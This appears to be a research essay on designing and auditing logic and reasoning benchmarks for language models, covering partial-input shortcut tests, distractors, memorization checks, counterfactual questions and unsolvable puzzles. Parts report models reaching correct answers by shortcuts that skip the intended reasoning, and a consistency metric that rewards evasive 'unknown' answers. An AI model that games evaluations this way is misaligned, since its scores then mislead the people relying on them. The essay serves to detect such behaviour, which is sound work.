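The scores of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that one model's failure doesn't prove that an item is free of shortcuts. Haiku's score of 20.4% is weak evidence about the questions, because Ovcharov used Haiku's failures to select them. A designer who filters a benchmark this way should test the result with a stronger model that wasn't used in the filtering, and repeat the test as models improve.

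Partial-input tests can't rule out every shortcut, even with a strong model. Namjoo and colleagues cite a warning by Feng and colleagues (2019) that these tests can miss cues that appear only in the full input. The dinner item has such a cue, because R5 shortens the argument against Ben only in combination with R1 and R4. Testing a model on the question alone, or with a single rule, would not reveal it.

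A model can also use relevant knowledge to choose the right option without seeing the question. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Recognising the right phrase from the Civil Code takes some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can apply that law to a question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) similarly reports that when 12 models saw only the options, their written reasoning included both superficial shortcuts and less problematic strategies.

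The form of the options also affects how well models can guess the answer without the question. Ovcharov repeated the test on LEXam, a set of law exam questions with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Without the question, the models scored no better than chance. An option such as "Rules 1 and 3" in a logic benchmark has the same advantage. LLMEval-Logic and HyperLogic avoid the problem by asking for an answer instead of offering options.

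### From missing premises to single rules

These tests began with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence, and their classifier still chose the right label about 67% of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with about a third for random guessing. It could do this because the people who wrote the second sentences had left patterns in them, such as using negations to create contradictions. Poliak and colleagues extended the test to ten datasets, also in 2018.

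AFLite is a program that deletes the examples simple classifiers predict most easily. When Namjoo and colleagues used it to cut TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the remaining pairs had an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for their own method, Audit-Prune. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because the AUC is based on exactly the six features it targets, while AFLite looks for any pattern.

Researchers have run tests similar to the one-rule test on multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. For example, to say where the director of a film was born, a reader must first find out who directed it. In 2019, Min and colleagues showed that on HotpotQA, a popular set of such questions, a system that read one paragraph at a time did about as well as systems built to combine paragraphs. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues split the necessary facts between separate inputs and found that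 models kept much of their score. They later built MuSiQue, a dataset that chains simple questions so that each step depends on the one before.

*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks for single-statement shortcuts while constructing a logic benchmark. Its program generates formulas, lists the conclusions that follow from them, discards any conclusion that follows directly from a single formula, and then turns the formulas into sentences. The check guarantees that a right answer needs at least two statements, but it works only because the formulas come first. Designers who write the text first would have to run the check on an encoding of the text or on a model.

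### Telling a model how to think

Chung and colleagues also tried to measure how much their questions depend on logic. They left the text intact and told GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". They compared DivLogicEval with ReClor and LogiQA2, two sets of exam-style reasoning questions:

| Benchmark | Normal instruction | No logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DivLogicEval | 32.2% | 28.6% |
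| ReClor | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| LogiQA2 | 51.9% | 53.2% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that DivLogicEval relies more on logic than the other two. The results support this only weakly, because each test set has about 900 to 1,500 questions, so differences of one to four points could be partly chance. GPT-3.5's score on DivLogicEval was also close to the 25% expected from guessing to begin with, so it had little room to fall. And, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction may not have stopped the model from reasoning. The experiment would be worth repeating with newer models, which are much better at these questions. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 77.5% to 80.5% for three models from 2026 on a sample of 200 DivLogicEval questions.

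The opposite instruction, which forbids shortcuts, helps with a different problem. Success on a partial input shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when given the whole item.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how models solve complete problems. The researchers collected 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of AI judges look for solutions that skip the reasoning a problem is meant to test. The judges flagged 8.2% of the correct answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those by the much older GPT-4.1. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

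The exact percentages are uncertain. When Ren and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on about 300 solutions, the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. At those error rates, the judges would undercount shortcuts if more than about 30% of solutions really were shortcuts and overcount them if fewer were, although Ren and colleagues call all their figures lower bounds. The low figure for Gemini may also be partly due to the voting procedure. Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own work, so a Gemini solution counted as a shortcut only if both other judges agreed. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough.

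Deciding what counts as a shortcut is also difficult. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated the size of the primes, tried the ones nearby and found a match. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because the model searched instead of deriving the answer. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right. Searching would also be proper for a question that asks for every possible guest list, because solvers are meant to check the candidates.

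When Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the strictest version of the instruction had these effects:

| Share of all problems | Normal instruction | Shortcuts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Correct answer without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Model gave up | 0% | 22.5% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Fewer correct answers that used shortcuts accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and fewer soundly reasoned ones accounted for the other 3.4.

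For a logic item with a known shortcut such as R5, deleting the shortcut is usually a better test. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on R5. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model can do as well without R5, but it may still have used it when it was present.

### When a deletion breaks the item

Removing text can leave a problem that no longer makes sense. For example, the last rule of the reunion item applies "if none of these rules settles the matter". If an experimenter shows only that rule, the prompt doesn't specify what "these rules" are, so a wrong answer provides no evidence about the original item.

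Some puzzles include necessary information outside the numbered clues. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) examines 69 puzzles, nearly all from a puzzle website. Six of them have a single solution only if the solver also uses a fact in the introduction. Someone who hid the introduction, assuming it was only background, would make those six unsolvable.

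A deletion can also make a clear question ambiguous. If the dinner item loses a sentence saying that only the four named people are invited, a solver's encoding will still list only those four, but a careful reader will not assume that nobody else is invited.

Some models respond to an incomplete item by refusing to answer. When Ovcharov hid the question in a pilot with 199 exam questions, Haiku gave no usable answer to 27. If an experimenter counts refusals as wrong, a model can score below chance even on items full of cues. It is better to report refusals separately, tell the model plainly that information is missing, and have somebody read each shortened item before using it.

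### Adding a clue that should not matter

The reverse experiment adds a statement that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues popularized this method in 2024 with GSM-NoOp, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added statement is that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by about 65% in the worst case.

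In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a larger experiment with 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem had a version with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, and a version without it. The experiment tested 38 models, which answered every version five times. The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27.3 points.

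Akimitsu found no detectable difference in this effect between models that reason at length before answering and models that cannot. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the effect. On average, the models also rated problems that included the passage as easier, though they got more of them wrong.

The experiment compared problems with a misleading passage to problems without one, so some of the loss could come from the extra length alone. Length probably doesn't explain much of it, since the problems already had a median of 226 words. The average also covers models that solved anywhere from 27.4% to 83.4% of the original problems, so it doesn't predict how a new leading model would do.

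There is less evidence for logic puzzles. Bruun and Smart found that red herrings lowered o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points on their largest puzzles, but a single red herring lowered it by less than one point on average across all sizes. No type of red herring was clearly more harmful than the others. o3-mini solved only 42% of the largest puzzles, compared with 88% of puzzles of roughly similar size in ZebraLogic. Bruun and Smart say that red herrings can fully explain this gap, but the 15-point drop they measured is only about a third of it. The rest may come from other differences, such as their additional types of clue.

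This experiment can show whether a pure distractor is worth having, which a solver cannot. A designer can run the dinner item on several models with and without the remark that Ben has bought wine. If accuracy is the same, the remark is padding, at least for those models. If accuracy falls when the remark is present, it works as a distractor.

### Puzzles that a model already knows

A model may answer a shortened item correctly because it remembers the original. Experimenters can check for this by hiding the familiar words while keeping the logic.

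Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, altered the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, two famous grid puzzles whose solutions are widely available online. Both involve five houses, each with a resident, a drink, a pet and so on. Beyer and Reed translated the clues into symbols, replaced the contents, and turned the result back into sentences, keeping the chain of deductions the same. In some versions they swapped whole categories, for example hobbies for drinks. In others they kept the categories but changed every entry, so that a yellow house might become azure.

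Beyer and Reed measured the share of grid cells that a model filled in correctly, which would be 20% with random placement. On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect. When Beyer and Reed replaced all five categories, or every entry within them, both models scored close to 20%. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did well with two new categories but worse with more.

Memory is the most likely explanation for the near-perfect scores, because a model that had solved the original by reasoning should have solved the disguised versions too. The evidence from the Zebra puzzle is less clear, because most models did better on a reworded version than on the text found online. There were also only three disguised versions of each kind. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. The best current models solve almost every newly generated puzzle in ZebraLogic, so they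 would probably do well on the disguised versions.

Disguising a puzzle changes its wording but leaves the correct answer in the same place in the grid, so any large drop in accuracy must come from the wording. The riddle experiment described earlier changed the facts instead.

Ovcharov also tested for memorization by hiding one wrong option of an exam question and asking models to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the law, so a close match suggests that the model has seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Neither model was better at answering those questions from the options alone than it was at answering the others. The models had probably seen part of the exam, but this doesn't seem to explain their high scores without the question.

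The most reliable protection against contamination is to keep items secret. Akimitsu published the design of his experiment but not the 60 problems. LLMEval keeps 50 Base and 36 Hard items of LLMEval-Logic private, and uses them for its official ranking and later contamination checks. A model that does much better on the public items than on the private ones may have learned the public ones in training.

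However, 36 items can reveal only a large effect. If a model's true item accuracy is about 37%, its scores on the public and private Hard items could easily differ by up to 18 percentage points by chance alone. A model could therefore gain ten points from memorised items without the comparison showing it clearly. The 172 private sub-questions allow a finer comparison, though not as fine as 172 independent questions would, because a model tends to get questions about the same background right or wrong together. Each time LLMEval tests a commercial model, it also has to send the private items to the company that runs the model, which makes the items a little less secret.

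## Experiments that change the facts or leave the answer open

Hiding a clue shows whether a model can do without it, but an experimenter has to change a fact and check the new answer to learn whether the model works out its answer again. "What if" questions do this within a single item, since the prompt contains both the original situation and the change. Questions about what remains open test a related skill, because the model has to keep track of several possibilities instead of settling on the most likely one.

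The Hard part of LLMEval-Logic has 252 counterfactual ("what if") sub-questions, enough to compare with a baseline of the other 686, which concern the situation as described. Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups for seven models that reason at length before answering. All seven did worse on the counterfactual questions, by 3.6 to 11.0 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say this drop "isolates" the ability to recompute.

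### Does the drop isolate recomputation?

The two groups consist of different questions, so they may differ in more than whether the questions are counterfactual. The counterfactual group may contain more requests for full lists, which are harder than yes-or-no questions. Its questions may also have longer answers, or come later in an item, after the model has written several other answers. In the class reunion item, two combinations of rules are possible while the client call stands and three are possible without it, so the counterfactual question has the longer answer. This will often happen when a change removes a restriction, because more worlds are usually possible without it.

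HyperLogic offers some evidence on how much answer size matters. It splits its listing and counting questions into those with small answers and those with large ones (more than six listed cases, or a count above 12). GLM-5.3 made errors 2.3 times as often on the large answers as on the small ones, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro 1.9 times as often. Size made almost no difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made errors only 0.7 and 0.5 times as often on the large answers. So a difference in answer size could produce a counterfactual drop for some models and hide one for others.

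A drop of 3.6 points could easily be chance, while a drop of 11.0 points almost certainly isn't. For a model that gets about 70% of questions right, the difference in accuracy between groups of 686 and 252 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, assuming the questions are independent. All seven models answered the same questions, so their agreement isn't further proof. If the 252 counterfactual questions happen to be harder for some unrelated reason, every model will do worse on them.

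A better experiment would ask for the same answer in two ways. For the reunion, it needs a second version of the background in which there was never a client call:

| Correct answer | Ordinary question | "What if" question |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1; none | Background with the call | Background without the call: suppose there were one |
| Rules 1 and 3; 2 and 3; 3 alone | Background without the call | Background with the call: suppose the client cancels |

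Within each row, the question type and the correct answer stay the same, so a lower score in the right-hand column would reflect the added difficulty of revising the situation. Using both rows also balances changes that add possibilities against changes that remove them. The experimenter should ask each question in a separate session so that question order can't affect the scores. Some of the drop might still come from reading an extra sentence. A third version could measure this effect by supposing something irrelevant, such as a different dessert.

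### What went wrong at the reunion

Wrong answers can reveal more than the average drop, because different mistakes leave different answers behind. The table shows which rules apply in each of the twelve worlds if the client cancels, depending on Xiaomai's status and the two ambiguous guests:

| Xiaomai's status | Neither guest is an old friend (1 world) | At least one is (3 worlds) |
|---|---|---|
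| Definitely going | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Definitely not going | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Unsettled | 3 | 3 |

Four worlds give Rules 1 and 3, three give Rules 2 and 3, and five give Rule 3 alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus listed only the last of these three results.

None of the three models repeated the old answer, "Rule 1, or none". None gave "Rules 1 and 3, or Rule 3 alone" either, which a model could have reached by adding Rule 3 to each of the old combinations. That answer misses the combination of Rules 2 and 3, because the client call had ruled out Rule 2 the first time.

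The three models' answer follows if Xiaomai's status is fixed as unsettled. Fixing it removes eight of the twelve worlds, and both missing combinations with them. The two guests then no longer matter, because Rule 2 applies only if Xiaomai is definitely not going. The models had made the same mistake on a baseline question about this item, before anything changed, so their counterfactual error isn't evidence that they failed to recompute. A model would list only Rule 3 whether it recomputed everything with Xiaomai's status fixed or patched an old answer containing the same mistake.

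Researchers could therefore improve the comparison in LLMEval-Logic by counting, for each counterfactual question, only the models that correctly answered the matching baseline question. If a model answers the baseline question correctly but fails after the change, that is much better evidence of a problem with recomputation, although its answer may still have more than one explanation. For example, a model would also answer "Rules 1 and 3, or Rule 3 alone" if it recomputed carefully but assumed that neither guest was an old friend.

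The wording of the item may have encouraged the models' mistake. The rules depend on whether Xiaomai is "definitely" going, and three messages about her contradict one another. A reader could reasonably conclude that nobody knows, so her status *is* "unsettled". That reading uses "unsettled" to describe the evidence, but in the item it is one of three possible facts about her. The background explicitly leaves all three open, so the answer key is right, but the reader has to recognize that even whether her status is unsettled is unknown.

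The designer could avoid this by saying that Xiaomai is either going or not going, and that the messages don't settle which. This is close to the HyperLogic convention of having no "unknown" value. The reunion would then have eight worlds instead of twelve, but both questions would keep the same answers. If the three models listed all three combinations in the new version, the old wording probably caused the earlier omissions. If they still listed only Rule 3, they have a more general tendency to omit possibilities.

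### Why whole items are harder than single questions

One early mistake can spoil several answers in the same item, as the mistake about Xiaomai's status did, so item accuracy can differ from what independent errors would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76.0% of the Hard sub-questions in LLMEval-Logic correctly, and an item has 4.94 sub-questions on average. If its errors were independent, it would answer every sub-question correctly in about 26% of items (0.76^4.94), but it did so in 37.5%.

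So its errors cluster, with several in some items and none in others. It got about 225 sub-questions wrong across about 119 items, an average of 1.9 per failed item. The clustering is moderate. The same 225 errors could have produced an item accuracy anywhere from zero to about 76%, depending on how they were distributed across items.

The same calculation for HyperLogic-Base, which has 4.73 sub-questions per item, gives a similar result. The table also shows scores on HyperLogic-Hard, where each item has only one question. (The figures for Claude Opus 5 leave out items that its service refused to process.)

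| Model | Base sub-questions | Base items if errors were independent | Base items | Hard items, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 70% | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 57% | 74.2% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 38% | 57.9% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.9% | 41% | 52.5% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.2% | 37% | 51.8% | 9.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2% | 15% | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 23% | 44.6% | 5.0% |

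GLM-5.3 has the largest gap, partly because it reached its output limit before giving a usable answer in 99 of its 585 runs. If all the sub-questions in those runs were scored as wrong, they account for about half of its errors. In the remaining runs, its sub-question accuracy was about 81% and its item accuracy about 55%, similar to the results for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone looking for patterns in a model's errors should set aside unfinished answers first.

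A shared shortcut would also make results cluster. In the wedding example, a model would get every seating question right if it noticed the rule about alphabetical order, and might get them all wrong if it didn't. But results would also cluster if a model misread the background or if some items were harder than others. For example, if Gemini 3.1 Pro got 92% of the sub-questions right in half of the LLMEval-Logic items and 60% in the other half, it would average 76% and complete about 37% of the items, which is almost exactly the observed figure, without using any shortcut.

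A lack of clustering does not rule out shortcuts either. A master rule might settle four of an item's five sub-questions and leave the fifth as hard as before, so models that failed the item would tend to get only that one wrong. In HyperLogic-Base, 70% of the items that GPT-5.6 Sol failed had only one wrong sub-question, as did 56% of those that Claude Opus 5 failed. These items may have had four easy sub-questions and one hard one, or the model may have reasoned well and slipped once.

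Clusters are more useful for choosing which items to examine. If many models answer either all or none of an item's questions correctly, a designer can look for a rule that all the questions depend on, delete it, compute the new answers with a solver and run the models again. If accuracy on all the questions falls together, the models were probably relying on that rule. But a rule can be central to an item without being a shortcut, so the designer still has to check whether the rule alone is enough to answer the questions.

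### Missed cases and "what if" errors

For HyperLogic-Base, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assign each wrong answer to one of nine categories. Missed cases and wrongly added cases together made up 50% to 64% of each model's errors. Another 12% to 26% were misreadings of the text. Only 1% to 4% were counterfactual errors, which they define as carrying original facts into a changed situation or mixing the two.

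This is consistent with the drop in LLMEval-Logic, because a drop is the difference between error rates on two groups of questions, while a category's share depends on the total number of errors. Suppose a model gets 25% of baseline questions and 32% of counterfactual ones wrong, with the two types mixed in the proportions used in LLMEval-Logic. The extra seven points account for only about 7% of all its errors. For drops of 3.6 and 11.0 points, the shares are about 4% and 11%.

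The categories also overlap. A model that patches its old reunion answer misses the combination of Rules 2 and 3. This is a missed case caused by a counterfactual error, but the classifier could assign only one category. If it usually labeled errors by their visible effect, it would undercount counterfactual errors. Some of the difference may also be real, since the two versions of the benchmark have different items and tested different models.

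People could test this directly by reading a sample of the cases the model missed on counterfactual questions and checking whether each was possible before the change. Missed cases that were already possible, like Rule 1 at the reunion, suggest that the model dropped a possibility early. If most of the missed cases became possible only after the change, like Rule 2, patching becomes a more likely explanation.

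Six of the seven models missed valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added invalid ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did each about equally often. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models rule out possibilities too early, which fits the reunion answers. Claude Opus 5 may also have stopped searching too soon on the items it got wrong. On the hardest third of the Base items, its median wrong response used 9,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 73,400 for correct ones. But GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote more when they were wrong, so stopping early can't be the general explanation.

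Models seem better at keeping possibilities open when they can use code. When the seven models could write and run programs, they averaged about 36% on HyperLogic-Hard and 55.6% on its questions built around uncertainty or multiple answers. A program can go through every case without stopping early, though it can still apply a wrong rule to all of them. These questions also differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that uncertainty itself is easier with code.

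### Familiar puzzles with changed facts

A model can also carry over an answer from its training data. Researchers test for this by altering a famous puzzle, as in the riddle experiment described earlier. They don't tell the model about the change, as they would in a counterfactual question.

*PHANTOM RECALL* contains 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Its designers changed numbers or conditions so that each version has a new answer, often an obvious one. For example, one version of the puzzle about measuring out four litres with jugs includes a jug that already holds four litres. Models were nearly perfect on the originals, but three people checked the answers to the altered versions and found much lower scores:

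| Model | Correct answers to the 149 altered versions |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

The altered puzzles may have caused some of the errors. In a well-known problem, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the question is how likely they are to collide. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is zero. Three models gave the original answer of 3/4. One response noted the odd phrase and interpreted it as "randomly pick a direction". That interpretation could come from memory of the original problem, but it is also a sensible way to read a sentence that looks like a typo.

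In another version, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The intended answer is that the dog is bald. "The river is frozen" counts as wrong, which is fair given the heat, but a bald dog isn't the only other possible explanation. The designers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended versions to narrow the possible answers. The rewrite of this one asks whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

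They also tried to reduce errors with a stricter prompt, which told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and check the answer against the question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points for five small open models. Because the prompt combined several instructions, the improvement doesn't show how many errors came from recalling memorised solutions.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, included a control for this. They turned 97 well-known puzzles into easy "unpuzzles" by making small edits. One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Proving that the chameleons can never all become the same colour takes some mathematics. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one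 can meet a yellow one, and then all of them are maroon.

For 64 of the unpuzzles with simple answers, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. Beyer and Reed used the same idea in their disguised grid puzzles.

| Model | Originals (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | New setting (64) |
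|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions, by 13 to 62 points. On the smaller set, all nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. o3's five-point improvement is only about three puzzles, but the fact that every model improved suggests that memory caused some of the errors.

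It probably didn't cause all of them. In the new setting, o1 still got only 59% right, compared with 77% on the original versions of the same 64 puzzles. Either some supposedly trivial questions were hard for o1, or their answers were less obvious than intended. Malek and colleagues also read the solutions and found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97, including 32 of its 39 wrong answers. In 22 of those, the solution was almost the same as the original puzzle's.

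The other six solutions with leftover material ended in correct answers. For the chameleons, o1 set up the mathematical argument from the original puzzle, found that it no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour was possible. That doesn't follow, because a single colour could still have been impossible for some other reason.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones in each study generally did better. The results don't explain the drop in LLMEval-Logic, because its items are not famous puzzles with solutions widely available online. But a designer who suspects that models match an item's theme to a typical solution could use the same control.

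### Puzzles with no solution

A change can also make the rules contradict each other, so that no world is possible. If the reunion item gained a rule that the speaker must attend and another that the speaker must stay at home, no assignment of facts would satisfy both. A model that always produces a plausible solution will miss the contradiction.

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,250 puzzles from ten games, including 1,350 unsolvable ones. The researchers made grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic unsolvable by adding a constraint that conflicts with the others, and navigation puzzles unsolvable by breaking the connection between the start and the destination. The prompts explicitly allow "unsolvable" as an answer.

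Allowing models to answer "unsolvable" creates another problem, because a model can choose that answer after failing to find a solution. Liang and colleagues therefore read samples of correct "unsolvable" answers from four models and checked whether the reasoning justified them. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B usually identified a real contradiction, while Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M1 more often gave the answer without justifying it. When they got an unsolvable puzzle wrong, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M1 were also more likely than the other two to force a solution or repeat themselves until they ran out of space.

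Accuracy on unsolvable puzzles means little without accuracy on solvable ones, because a program that always printed "unsolvable" would get all 1,350 unsolvable puzzles right and the other 3,900 wrong. Designers can also ask the model to name a small set of conflicting clues and use a solver to check that they conflict.

Current models recognise contradictions well when the question asks about them directly. In the HyperLogic paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score between 97.0% and 98.0% on a sample of SATBench, where every question is of this kind. It is less certain that they would notice an unannounced contradiction in the middle of a long item. A designer could test this by adding one conflicting rule to a sound item and asking the usual questions.

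### Giving no answer and keeping an answer open

If the clues leave several worlds possible, "it isn't settled" can be the correct answer, but a model that hasn't understood the item can also give it as a safe answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) shows how a common consistency test can reward this kind of evasion.

The method prompts a model twice, once to ask whether a statement follows from the text and once to ask whether its opposite does. It then adds the two probabilities of "yes". If both are high, the answers contradict each other. If both are low, the answers are consistent but support neither the statement nor its opposite. A total near 1, with one probability high and the other low, means the answers favor one of the two.

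On 204 examples from FOLIO, Qwen2.5-3B almost never contradicted itself, but it took a position on only 7.4% of them, or about 15 examples. TinyLlama-1.1B took a position on 79.4% and was inconsistent to some degree on every example. A ranking by consistency alone would have put Qwen first, even though it rarely answered. The experiment used four very small models, with one to three billion parameters, so the percentages can't be applied to leading models. The three 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on FOLIO scored 84.5% to 86.0%, which they could not have done by avoiding answers.

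A model should commit to true or false exactly when the text settles the matter. Some FOLIO conclusions are correctly labelled "unknown", and a model should take no position on those, so a score for commitment has to take account of the correct answers.

A logic benchmark can do this by pairing each open question with a closed one. In the reunion item, the designer could add a statement that Xiaomai is definitely going. If the client cancels, the only possible combination is then Rules 1 and 3, whereas the original item allowed three combinations. A model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that answers "it can't be determined" whenever messages conflict will fail the closed version, and one that always picks the most likely outcome will fail the open version.

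A model can also get a respectable score on yes-or-no questions by always giving the same answer. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) addresses this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers unrelated to the correct ones, and −1 for answers that are always the opposite. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, however often "yes" is correct.

The benchmark has 40,886 questions about 165 dynamical systems, which are mathematical descriptions of how something changes over time. Many such systems behave differently when a single number changes. For example, a simple model of an animal population may alternate between two sizes at one growth rate and fluctuate chaotically at a higher one. A "what if" question can ask what happens at the new rate, where the old answer may no longer hold.

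Across 14 models, Thomas found a coefficient of 0.05 on questions about the points where a system's behaviour changes, compared with 0.52 on deductions from stated premises. Two models had negative coefficients on the first type, so their answers tended to be the reverse of the correct ones. These results may overstate the models' failure to recompute, because those questions also require a model to know or calculate how each system behaves, while the deduction questions supply the information it needs.

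The earlier *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), with 621 questions about 30 systems, found an even sharper contrast. Models got 91% to 94% of individual questions right but none of the questions that combined several steps. Independent errors can't explain a score of zero, because a model that is right 92% of the time at each of five steps should get all five right about 66% of the time. Something else must make the combined questions harder, or the grading must have been unusually strict.

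Thomas could test whether the models lack knowledge or fail to use it by stating in the prompt how each system behaves on either side of the transition, then asking what follows when the number changes. If the coefficient rose to about 0.5, the models had mainly lacked the facts. If it stayed near zero, they had failed to update their answers even when given the facts.
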